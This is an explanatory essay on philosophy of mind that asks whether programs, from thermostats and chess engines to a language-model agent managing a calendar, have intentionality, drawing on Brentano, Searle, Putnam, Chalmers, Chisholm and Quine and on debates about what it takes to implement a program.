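# Intentionality in Programs: Are Software Agents More Like Stones or More Like Minds?

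## What is intentionality, and why compare a program with a stone?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought of a piano is about a piano, and the printed word "rain" is about rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives "aboutness" as a synonym. Philosophers have disputed since antiquity how thoughts come to have this property. A newer dispute concerns computer programs, which work with symbols that people read as prices, chess positions or names. It is unclear whether the aboutness belongs to the programs or only to the readers. A stone is a useful comparison because it is a piece of matter, as a computer is, and almost nobody thinks it is about anything.

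When a stone rolls down a hillside, people say that rain loosened the soil under it, and anyone who says it wanted to reach the valley is joking. An old mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools until it closes a switch, which turns on the heating. People sometimes say the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, though few would defend the remark if questioned. A chess program works through the positions that its possible moves could lead to, scores them, and plays the move with the best score. Its opponents say that it is after their bishop or that it saw the fork coming, and describing it this way helps them choose a reply.

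The last case is a language-model agent. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training rather than hand-written rules. The model has learned to predict text, and has usually been trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. Engineers can connect one to a calendar and an email account. Someone then asks it to move a dentist's appointment, and it checks the calendar, finds a clash on Thursday, emails the dentist and reports the new date. Its user will say that it knew about the clash and was trying to avoid it, and may have no other convenient way to describe what happened.

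Ordinary talk about what things want or believe becomes more literal as we move from stones to software agents. This is weak evidence about whether they actually want or believe anything, since people also plead with their cars, and such talk would be just as convenient if it were always figurative.

### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion of intentionality starts from a passage in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) by the German philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. "Every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself," Brentano wrote. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. He added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this, and he proposed to define mental phenomena by it. Philosophers now use "Brentano's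 thesis" to mean the claim that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

The thesis is a claim about the world and could be false. Speaks (2007) insists on this in *Intentionality*, because if "intentionality" just means aboutness, nothing in its definition ties it to minds. This matters for programs because if intentionality were mental by definition, nobody could ask whether a program has it without first settling whether the program has a mind.

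Critics have objected to both halves of the thesis. They cite pains and moods as mental states that are not about anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) replies that even an anxiety with no particular object is at least about the anxious person, and that two pains that feel exactly alike, one in each hand, still differ in what they are about because they seem to be in different places. The claim that only mental states are about something looks weaker, since words, maps and fuel gauges are also about things. Defenders of Brentano answer by distinguishing the aboutness a thing has for itself from the aboutness it gets from people. Much of the dispute over programs depends on this distinction.

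Brentano's aims were narrower than his reputation suggests. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, explains that "phenomenon" in 1874 meant an appearance, so the "physical phenomena" of the famous passage are colours, sounds and warmth as people experience them, not rocks or brains. Brentano wanted to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. His term "intentional inexistence" meant that the object exists *in* the mental act, not that it fails to exist. Crane makes the case more fully in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, where he adds that Brentano was not concerned with physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

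The anti-materialist version dates from the 1950s, when the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm recast Brentano's thesis as a claim about sentences and used it to argue that no account in physical terms could capture the mental. W. V. Quine then attributed that claim to Brentano in *Word and Object* (1960), and a generation of philosophers followed him. So the argument "no physical thing is about anything, a computer is a physical thing, therefore no computer is about anything" needs support for its first premise that Brentano did not provide.

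### Intention, intensionality and consciousness

The words "intention" and "intentionality" both go back to a Latin word for aiming or stretching towards something. An intention is a plan or commitment to do something, such as finish an article by Friday. Intentions have intentionality because they are about something, in this case finishing the article. Beliefs, fears and memories also have intentionality, though they are not plans, and Speaks notes that intentions are no more central to the subject than any of these. Whether a thermostat has a state about the temperature is therefore a different question from whether it plans anything.

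Intensionality, with an *s*, is a logical feature of sentences. *Intensionality* (Christmas, 1998) explains that the truth of most sentences depends only on which things they refer to, but in an intensional context it also depends on how they refer to them. Suppose that Dolly is the world's most famous sheep. John may believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly is famous, because he has never heard of Dolly. Replacing "the world's most famous sheep" with "Dolly" therefore turns a true report of his belief into a false one, even though both expressions refer to the same sheep.

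Chisholm hoped to use this feature as a test for intentionality, but two examples from Speaks show that the test fails in both directions. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" reports a case of aboutness, yet it stays true whichever of the river's names we use. In the other example, the animals that have hearts are the same animals that have kidneys, and mammals run a higher risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts. Replacing "hearts" with "kidneys" makes that explanation false, although it has nothing to do with minds or symbols. So we can't find out whether a chess program has aboutness by checking the logic of the sentences people use to describe it.

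Consciousness is harder to separate from intentionality. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as feeling a toothache or smelling coffee. The nagging quality of the toothache does not seem to be about anything, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even if the pain as a whole is about the tooth. A woman in dreamless sleep experiences nothing, but she still believes that there is a post office on her street, and her belief is about the post office. *Syntax, Semantics, and Intentionality*, part of a book on artificial intelligence, uses the distinction to set aside whether computers could feel pain and ask whether their internal states could be about things even if the computers felt nothing.

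None of this proves that aboutness can exist where there has never been any experience. Brentano thought that every mental phenomenon was conscious, and some philosophers today hold that all aboutness ultimately depends on consciousness. The example of the sleeping woman does not refute them, since she wakes up. But their view needs its own argument, so being certain that a language-model agent feels nothing is not enough to show that its states are about nothing.

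### What makes aboutness puzzling

A state that is about something usually also represents it as being a certain way, and philosophers call this the state's content. Tom's belief that it will rain and Jane's hope that it will are different kinds of state with the same content. Three features of such states have made them hard to explain in terms of ordinary facts about the world.

The object of a thought need not exist. For example, a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who is fictional. Brentano addressed this only in 1911, in an appendix that changed his earlier view. He observed that if one house is larger than another, the other house must exist and have a size. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. He concluded that thinking of an object may not be a true relation and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

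A thought can also be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that many people believe tomatoes are vegetables and not fruit. By the botanist's standard these people are mistaken, but their belief is still about tomatoes and not some other plant that really is a vegetable. This is misrepresentation, in which a state describes its object falsely while still being about it. Any theory of aboutness has to explain how that is possible.

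Finally, a thought presents its object under one description and not another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for Venus as it appears in the evening and in the morning, respectively. Ava sees Hesperus in the evening and believes that Hesperus is shining. She takes "Phosphorus" to name a different planet, so she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. She is perfectly rational, and what she believes about Venus depends on how she thinks of it.

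A stone can be next to a gatepost only if the gatepost exists. It cannot be next to the gatepost by mistake. And if the gatepost is also the oldest piece of oak in the village, then the stone is next to the oldest piece of oak in the village, whether or not anyone knows it. Likewise, a stone can be heavier than a brick only if the brick exists, it cannot be heavier by mistake, and it outweighs the brick however the brick is described. Distance makes no difference. The stone and the Moon attract each other across some 380,000 kilometres, but this relation also requires the Moon to exist and holds whatever anyone calls it.

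The contrast is clearest for belief. Knowledge, unlike belief, cannot be false, so nobody knows that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did. Simple seeing does not depend on how its object is described. The French novelist Romain Gary also wrote under the name Ajar, so anyone who saw Gary in the street saw Ajar, whoever she thought he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both cases as problems for Chisholm's tests. They are also a reason not to require a program to have all three features before crediting it with aboutness.

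Even a simple, true belief is puzzling. Ava can believe that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist, although she has never seen him. Her belief seems to be a state inside her, yet it would be a different belief if it weren't about Jospin, who may be hundreds of miles away. We need to explain how an inner state can depend for its identity on a distant thing, even if we consider only people and not computers.

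### Original, derived and as-if

A belief that it is raining is about the rain without anybody having to interpret it. Philosophers call this original intentionality, though some, including John Searle, call it "intrinsic". The printed word "rain" is also about rain, but only because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When people say that water "seeks" the sea, they speak figuratively, because water has no aim that it could be wrong about or fail to reach. This is called as-if intentionality, but it is not a kind of intentionality. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's philosophy, reports that Searle applies only the intrinsic kind to mental states and uses the other two labels only for things that are not mental.

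Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse. The sentence "it is raining" has derived intentionality because it literally means something, and a person who denied this would be wrong about English. Water has only as-if intentionality, since it doesn't literally seek anything even when we describe it that way. A stone on a hillside isn't about anything, but it acquires derived intentionality if two farmers agree that it marks the boundary between their fields. A visitor can then ask what the stone stands for and get a correct answer, although the stone hasn't physically changed.

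One of the best-developed theories of how people give words meaning comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice and others. A speaker means something on a particular occasion by intending to produce a belief in her listeners, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. An expression's meaning in a community then depends on what its members mean, or would mean, when they use it. On this account, the aboutness of words reduces to the aboutness of intentions. Critics reply that people also use language in silent thought, with no listener, and that some normal conversation lacks such elaborate intentions. Speaks nevertheless finds wide, though not universal, agreement that some explanation of this general sort will succeed.

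A defender of Brentano can use this distinction to restate the disputed half of his thesis as the claim that only mental states have *original* intentionality. Maps and fuel gauges are then no longer counterexamples. According to the Routledge entry, anyone who established that a computer had original intentionality would naturally say that the computer has a mind, and few further questions would remain. It makes an exception for philosophers who look for the basis of aboutness in causal patterns that are not themselves mental. Others, including the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, reject any sharp line between original and derived intentionality.

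### Programs, processes, agents and matter

The word "program" covers three things that need separate names. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as the one children learn for long multiplication. A program expresses an algorithm as instructions that a machine can carry out. While it is only stored on a disk or printed in a book, it does nothing. A running process is the activity of a particular machine as it carries out the program. It starts at a certain time, uses electricity and can crash. Two computers running the same chess program host two processes, and one may be winning its game while the other is losing.

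A software agent is a program that senses an environment, acts in it over time and pursues goals someone has assigned, without step-by-step direction. In a language-model agent, surrounding software gives the model a text containing the task and a list of available tools, and the model produces more text. If that text is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Most of the computation inside the model consists of multiplying and adding numbers fixed by training.

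Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, distinguishes three levels of describing a computer: the physical level of switches and currents, the syntactic level of the algorithm, and the symbolic level of what the computation is about. For the chess program, these are voltages in a chip, strings of ones and zeros changed according to rules, and a knight that threatens a rook. Müller points out that 1010110 can represent the letter "V", the number 86 or a shade of grey, depending on the convention in force. The digits alone don't determine which of these they represent. It is disputed whether the rest of the machine, with its connections to keyboards, cameras and the world outside, can determine this.

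The serious candidates for original aboutness are running processes, or whole systems that include them, rather than programs as written text. Instructions printed in a book are like any other text, and hardly anyone claims more than derived aboutness for them. *Syntax, Semantics, and Intentionality* explains why running processes are tempting candidates. AI programs build plans, compare options and apply rules, and it is difficult to describe any of this without saying what the plans and options are about. A sceptic can accept this description and reply that a letter is also hard to describe without saying what it is about, even though its aboutness is derived.

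Material properties are the properties by which natural science describes things, such as mass, charge, structure (the arrangement of a thing's parts) and causal role (what brings a state about, and what it brings about). *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an essay on Searle's account of technical objects, describes his distinction between features that exist independently of any observer, such as the mass and charge of an electron, and features that exist only relative to observers. If someone props a door open with a stone, the stone has its mass independently of any observer, but it is a doorstop only relative to observers.

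The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes, expected the physicists' final list of basic properties to include spin, charm and charge, but not aboutness. That absence would prove little by itself, since digestion will not be on the list either. Nobody concludes that digestion is unreal or outside nature, because biologists can say which structures and causal processes make it up. It is unclear whether anybody can do the same for aboutness.

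### The three questions in dispute

Philosophers who seek an account in the terms of natural science have worked for decades on whether a purely material thing can have original aboutness, and they disagree even about how much progress they have made. Mendelovici and Bourget (2023) argue that there has been little. They require an account to show that its proposed basis is sufficient for intentionality and to give the right verdicts on the cases it covers. Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, disagrees.

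Searle and Dennett disagree about whether programs have intentionality. Searle argues that any meaning a program has comes from people, while Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. Showing that matter can have intentionality would not settle their dispute, because brains might have it through something that computers lack. If no purely material thing can be about anything, that would count against computers, but it would also mean that people are more than matter, since they plainly have thoughts about things.

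The question may not be well formed. An engineer can say exactly how the metal strip in the thermostat bends and when the switch closes. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether the thermostat *really* represents the temperature may be asking about a further fact, or only about how to use the word "represents". If the question is only about the word, the same may hold for the chess program and the language-model agent. We would then settle the dispute over what they are really about by deciding how to use the word, rather than by discovering a fact about them.

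## Does running a program make a machine different from a stone?

Most people would say that a computer differs from a stone because the computer runs programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) observes that a customer who was sold an ordinary rock as a computer should probably get a refund. Yet it is hard to say what the rock lacks. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a stone or a wall runs every program too. If they are right, running a chess program can't be what makes a machine's states about chess, unless the states of stones are about chess as well.

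Philosophers call the relation between a physical thing and the program it runs "implementation". It needs explaining because mathematicians define programs without mentioning any physical thing. The simplest kind of program for this purpose is a finite automaton, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. One such automaton has two states, A and B, and the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A. To say that a lump of matter runs this automaton, we have to pair the lump's physical states with A and B so that its physical changes match the rule. On the most liberal account of implementation, the lump runs the automaton if such a pairing exists.

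### Putnam's theorem

In the 1960s Putnam championed the idea that mental states are like the states of a computer program, but he attacked it in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). There he claimed to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). By "realization" he meant implementation. An open system is one affected by its surroundings, so stones are open systems.

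Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof in detail. The proof starts from the premise that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason was that light and gravity from some natural clock always reach the object and change it slightly. A stone at 12:01 is therefore in a different state from the one it was in at 12:00.

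Suppose we observe a stone for four minutes. We call the collection of all the total states it passes through in the first minute s1, and the collections for the next three minutes s2, s3 and s4 respectively. The collections don't overlap, because no total state recurs. We then define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".

| Time | Physical state of the stone | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
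| 12:00 to 12:01 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | s4 | B |

The stone has gone A, B, A, B, as the rule requires, so on the liberal account it has run the automaton. Putnam's own example lasted seven minutes, but neither the duration nor the choice of automaton matters. For a machine that goes from A to B to C and back to A, we define A as "s1 or s4", B as s2 and C as s3, and the stone also counts as having run that machine during the same four minutes. A chess program playing one game goes through a vast but finite series of states. If we leave out the opponent's moves for now, we can divide the stone's afternoon into the same number of slices and pair each slice with a state of the program.

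Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out "s1 or s3", so he does not argue that it isn't a real physical state. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is more hopeful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires physical states that are grouped together to resemble one another, and the stone's first and third minutes share nothing that the second lacks. Resemblance seems unlikely to be enough by itself, though, because a computer may hold the same digit as an electric charge in one place and a magnetised patch in another. Godfrey-Smith suggests combining his condition with causal ones.

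### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion, though without a construction like Putnam's, in his address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same form as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

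Searle's main point was that "syntax", the arrangement of symbols that a program works on, is not a physical feature of anything. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody claims to be able to make one out of pigeons. But people who write about computation do say that trained pigeons could make up a computer, since all it needs is something that we can treat as 0s and 1s. A physical process, he argued, is a computation only for someone who interprets it as one, much as a stone is a doorstop only for those who use it as one. This goes further than his better-known Chinese room argument, which accepts that the symbols are there and denies that rules for handling them produce meaning.

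Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, one that included the causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the conclusion that the wall runs Wordstar. He denied that it would help with the deeper problem, which is that nothing runs a program except relative to an observer. So the claim in his address that everything runs every program needs a separate answer from the claim about observers.

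### What the stone would have done

Chalmers replies to Putnam that running a program requires more than going through the right states on one occasion. The rule "A leads to B" is true of a machine only if the machine *would* go into B whenever it was in A, however it got there. The stone fails this requirement in two ways.

It fails even for the changes that took place. The stone went from A to B at 12:01, but if a cloud had covered the sun or a passer-by had kicked it, it might have entered a state that belongs to none of the four collections. Putnam argued that because the stone was in A, it had to go to B next. But his argument relied on information about everything that would act on the stone during the next minute, and Chalmers objects that this comes close to fixing the next state in advance.

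The stone also fails to match the automaton's rules for transitions that did not occur. Suppose the automaton has two further states, C and D, and a rule that C leads to D. If the automaton never entered either state on this run, nothing in the stone corresponds to them. Putnam has matched the stone to what Chalmers calls a trace, the record of one run. A trace is like a newspaper's list of the moves in a chess game, which does not specify replies to a different opening.

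Chalmers then shows that a weaker form of Putnam's theorem can survive both objections. He considers an object with a "clock", a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that can take many positions and stays in whichever one it is put. [3,1] stands for the third clock state with the dial in position 1. In the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the object goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, which we pair with the automaton states that came up. State C did not come up, so we use the second dial position and pair [1,2] with C and [2,2] with D. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and radioactive decay might supply a clock, so a stone may well run every automaton of this simple kind.

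This is not a serious problem, because these automata are trivial. They take no input, so each state has only one possible successor, and the machine follows a single sequence of states that ends in a loop. Chalmers compares such a machine to a wind-up toy. A chess program is different because its next state depends on both its present state and the opponent's move. A stone that goes through the same series of states regardless of the opponent's moves is not running a chess program.

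### Inputs and separate parts

Putnam knew that his general theorem does not cover systems with inputs and outputs, so he made a weaker claim about them. He argued that anything that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs. This does not imply that a stone runs every program, but it would mean that a machine's internal workings make no difference to which program it runs. The theory that minds depend on internal organisation would then be no better than behaviourism, which ties the mind to behaviour alone.

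His construction again ignores the inputs that the machine never received, but we can repair it again by adding a part that records every input. Chalmers illustrates the result with two machines. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If we fit the first machine with a dial and a recorder, it satisfies the definition for implementing the prime-tester, although it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" and concludes that we have been describing programs too coarsely.

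He solves this by describing a state as a list of parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each part has its own value, and a rule determines its next value from the other parts and the input. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

A chess program might store the board in sixty-four memory locations, one for each square. If an engineer changes only the entry for one square, the program continues from the altered position and may choose a different move. To claim that a stone runs this program, we would have to find sixty-four regions in the stone that we could vary one at a time, getting the right result for each combination. Labelling whole states of the stone after the event, as we did earlier, won't work here, because labels that suit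 one combination give the wrong result when we recombine the parts.

Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts a system as running the program if every part stores a complete copy of all the others at each step. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size, and it soon outgrows the known universe. No stone can do this, but the system is logically possible. Chalmers suggests also requiring that the same kind of mechanism underlie each transition, but he does not work this condition out. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since real computers move data around in memory as space becomes free.

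His answer to the wall argument still holds despite these gaps. A computer often runs several programs at once, and a person can choose which one to talk about. But whether the wall meets the conditions for running Wordstar doesn't depend on anyone's choice, and it almost certainly doesn't meet them.

### Can events that never happen matter?

One objection to Chalmers's definition is that it relies heavily on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose someone disables a chess program's castling code before a game, and the program wins without either side castling. On Chalmers's definition, the machine was no longer implementing the full program, yet every physical event during the game could have been the same as if the code were intact. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar puzzle about consciousness in 1989. It seems implausible that blocking a connection in an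 idle part of a system would change or end the system's experience.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, presses the objection against Chalmers. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's full theorem, namely that an object can implement the trace of a program over a limited time. He then argues that unrealised possibilities cannot determine whether something has a mind.

The objection has some force for experience, which seems to depend on what is happening at the moment, but it is weaker for aboutness. A fuel gauge stuck at "half" is not measuring the fuel, even when the tank happens to be half full, because it would show the same reading if the tank were empty. So at least for instruments, we already accept that what would have happened matters. A stone matched to a chess game after the game has been played has the same problem as the stuck gauge.

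### Four accounts of running a program

The accounts of implementation differ most clearly over an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rock warms in the morning sun one degree at a time, from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces 0, 1, 0, 1 if its output feeds back into its input. We can pair the rock's temperatures T and T+2 with 0 and the other two with 1, which gives the same sequence.

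| Account | What running a program takes | Verdict on the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mapping | Physical changes that match the program's on the occasion in question | It runs the NOT gate, and every other automaton without inputs |
| Causal | Physical states that bring about their successors as the program requires, in unrealised cases too | It runs a few trivial automata, but not the NOT gate or a chess program |
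| Mechanistic | Organised parts with the function of processing states according to a rule | It runs nothing |
| Semantic | Suitable processing of states that represent something | It runs nothing, unless its states represent |

According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes on the subject rejects the bare mapping account's verdict, because we would then learn nothing about an object from being told that it is running a program. On the causal account, the rock does not run the program, because the sun warms it. Being at temperature T does not cause the rock to reach T+1, and in the evening it would cool instead. But the causal account still implies that every object computes something, since every object implements an automaton with a single state. Critics object that hurricanes and laptops then compute in the same sense. Defenders reply that the explanation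 lies in *which* computation an object performs, and a laptop's is very different from a hurricane's.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, the rock does not compute because its parts have no functions. The account also allows for mistakes. If a calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, we want to say that it has gone wrong, but on the causal account it has simply computed a different function. The mechanistic account also requires computers to process states that could exist in many different materials, and Maley criticizes it on this point in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. The account must also explain what gives a part its function. If the answer is always "the people who use it", Searle will say that computation depends on observers after all.

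A later book by Anderson and Piccinini returns to mapping with stricter conditions. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* explains that one version requires a computing system to be usable, which excludes any mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to manage. This requirement seems to rule out Chalmers's exploding machine, but it refers to users again.

Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a semantic account, on which laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meaning, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not compute. Most people want this result, but on this account, running a program is not independent evidence that a machine's states are about something, because the machine counts as running the program only if its states are about something.

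### The mapmaker argument of 2026

Searle's second claim, that computation exists only for an observer, has recently returned in the debate over machine consciousness. In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). The paper does not represent his employer's views, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, and Lerchner argues that computation requires an experiencing agent, a "mapmaker", to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation presupposes a conscious mind and therefore cannot produce one. He is writing about consciousness, but the argument would apply equally to original intentionality, because symbols that exist only through a mapmaker's divisions would get their aboutness from the mapmaker.

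In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) extend the argument to the mechanistic account. They argue that even if computation belongs to organised physical mechanisms, somebody has to choose which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends and how to interpret it, because the physical facts alone do not settle these choices. They still allow that a machine might be conscious, since they think consciousness depends on a kind of self-organising, metabolic activity that an artificial system might conceivably have.

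Lerchner's premise looks too strong for actual computers. Engineers build a memory cell so that it settles at one of two voltage levels and returns there after a small disturbance. They chose that design, but the cell would keep behaving this way even if everyone forgot about it. Choosing where to draw a boundary also does not make everything inside it a matter of choice. Meteorologists have to decide where a hurricane ends, but the damage its winds do to houses does not depend on that decision.

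Bishop and Nasuto have a better case about interpretation. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means 1. If high voltage means 0, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Chalmers can reply that the circuit implements both operations, and that both descriptions are objectively true. But then an objective account of implementation does not settle which operation the circuit is "really" performing.

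*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers the mapmaker argument by separating maps that depend on an observer from structures that do not. The companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), agrees that a table of stored answers does not become conscious because an observer labels its entries as mental states. On this view, the test is how a system's own states would change if someone intervened on them. This test does not prove that any machine is conscious, and the first paper assumes only that computational structure is a candidate for what matters. It also acknowledges that readers who reserve "computation" for symbols with an outside interpreter might not call its position computational functionalism.

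To that extent, the disagreement is about the word "computation". Searle wrote, in a line that Müller quotes, that "the electrical state transitions are intrinsic to the machine" even though the computation is not. Someone who agrees with him can refuse to call those transitions a computation and still accept that the computer, unlike the wall, has them.

### A causal difference without aboutness

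This causal difference separates the stone from the other three test cases. The thermostat's metal strip closes the switch when the room is cold, and would have left it open if the room had been warm. Its program, if we want to call it that, has two states and one input. The chess program has many parts that can vary separately, and its next move depends on how they combine. The language-model agent found a clash on Thursday and emailed the dentist. If the calendar had shown Thursday free, different text would have gone into the model, different numbers would have passed through it, and it might well have sent a different email. Engineers can test these dependencies by changing one thing and seeing what else changes, without deciding what any of the states mean.

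The tests would not show what the states mean, either. Chalmers's definition covers physical states, formal states and the transitions between them, but not what any state is about. A stomach also has separate parts that respond to what enters it, and would have responded differently to different food, but nobody thinks that digestion is about food. Chalmers calls his account "the easy half" of the story. The harder half is to show that the properties a computational description captures are the ones that give rise to minds.

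A farmer puts a counter at the entrance to a sheepfold, and a museum puts an identical one at its front door. Each counter adds one to a stored number whenever something breaks a beam of light. Both run the same program in the same way, and both pass every test that Chalmers proposes. If the number 40 is about sheep in the first counter and about visitors in the second, the difference cannot come from the program. The counters differ only in what passes through the beam and in what the farmer and the museum do with the total.

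## Can aboutness be one of the properties that natural science describes?

The farmer's counter and the museum's counter run the same program, so if one is about sheep and the other about visitors, the difference must come from something other than the program. It may come from the people who use the totals, but people are made of matter too, and it is no clearer how an arrangement of cells in the farmer's head comes to be about sheep.

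We can state the difficulty as four claims. Each looks plausible, but they cannot all be true.

1. Thinkers have states that are about things.
2. Thinkers are purely material.
3. Every property of a material thing is, or is fixed by, properties that natural science describes.
4. No property that natural science describes is aboutness or fixes it.

Ava believes that it will rain, so she has a state that is about rain. If she is purely material, then having that state is a property of a material thing, and that property must either be something natural science describes or be determined by something it describes. The last claim rules out both options.

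Philosophers call this kind of fixing "supervenience". One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, because nobody can change the picture without changing a pixel. For aboutness, the underlying properties may include a thing's surroundings and history, so two counters with identical insides could still be about different things. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that if beliefs supervene on physical facts, then some physical condition guarantees each belief. He finds it puzzling that a configuration of molecules could guarantee the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell.

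### Chisholm's sentences

A well-known case for the claim that natural science leaves out aboutness comes from Roderick Chisholm, who restated Brentano's thesis in terms of language. Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), calls a simple sentence "intentional" if it has at least one of three marks:

- It contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits it. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves open whether there are any honest men.
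- It contains a clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are tigers there.
- Exchanging two descriptions of the same thing can turn it from true to false, as with the report of John's belief about the world's most famous sheep.

Chisholm then claims that we can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences. To describe believing, perceiving or wanting, we need either those sentences or special terms that we need for nothing else. For example, someone could avoid "he takes it to be a deer" by writing that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but nobody would need that phrase to describe a stone.

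Chisholm's claim about the non-psychological looks doubtful, because explanations that cite causes or laws can also have the third mark, as the example of hearts and kidneys showed. But his own examples support it, including one about a machine. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" is an intentional sentence, but we can replace it with one about which keys someone presses and what the register prints. We can do the same for the thermostat. For the chess program, the replacement would be enormously long, but the code and the contents of the memory determine its move in every position. We could even replace "the agent knew about the clash" with an account of the text that entered the model and the numbers that resulted.

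This test puts every program in the same category as the cash register. A materialist will reply that a complete physical account of Ava's brain would predict her movements just as well. Chisholm could answer that such an account leaves out what she believes, but then he needs a reason to think a physical account of the register leaves nothing out.

His evidence that we cannot replace talk of belief is a series of failed attempts. One, based on a proposal by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, defines what "Hund" means for Karl, a German speaker, by the condition an object must meet for Karl to apply the word to it. But Karl may mistake a fox for a dog, and then the fox meets the condition. Counting only what he does more often than not doesn't solve the problem, because if that is the only fox he has ever met, his word "Fuchs" would not apply to it. The obvious fix is to refer to objects that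 Karl *believes* to be dogs, but this uses the word we wanted to explain.

On a second account, a bell is a sign of food for a dog if it affects the dog as food would. If one shared effect is enough, everything would be a sign of everything else, since every stimulus causes some activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it would be a sign of food only if the dog started eating it.

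Chisholm thought expectation offered the best hope of describing aboutness in the terms of natural science. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station, we might say that he is in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. But meeting her might not satisfy it if he takes her for a stranger, or if he thinks the station is the bus terminal and is surprised to find her there. To exclude such cases, we have to mention what he believes and whom he takes her to be.

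These failures do not prove that nobody will succeed. Chisholm claimed only that his thesis had "some justification" as long as nobody had carried out such a reduction. The definitions he examined also relied mainly on behaviour and bodily responses, whereas later theories use other facts, such as evolutionary history.

### Denying that anyone has beliefs

Quine agreed that nobody can explain talk of belief in other terms, but he kept a purely physical picture of the world and concluded instead that a science of belief would be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as one side of a dilemma. The other is to treat talk of belief as indispensable and reject the physical picture.

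Quine's reason came from translation. Suppose speakers of an unknown language tend to say "gavagai" when a rabbit is present. Nothing in their behaviour settles whether the word refers to a rabbit, a brief stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, as Neander explains in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*. Quine thought no other fact settles it either, and concluded that there is no fact about exactly what the speakers mean or believe.

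Quine did not want people to stop talking about beliefs. He thought that when we report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in her place and say what we would say there, and that we do this even for a mouse. We can do it for a chess program too. On Quine's view, people, chess programs and stones may differ in how useful it is to imagine ourselves in their place, but a strict scientific description of any of them would not mention beliefs.

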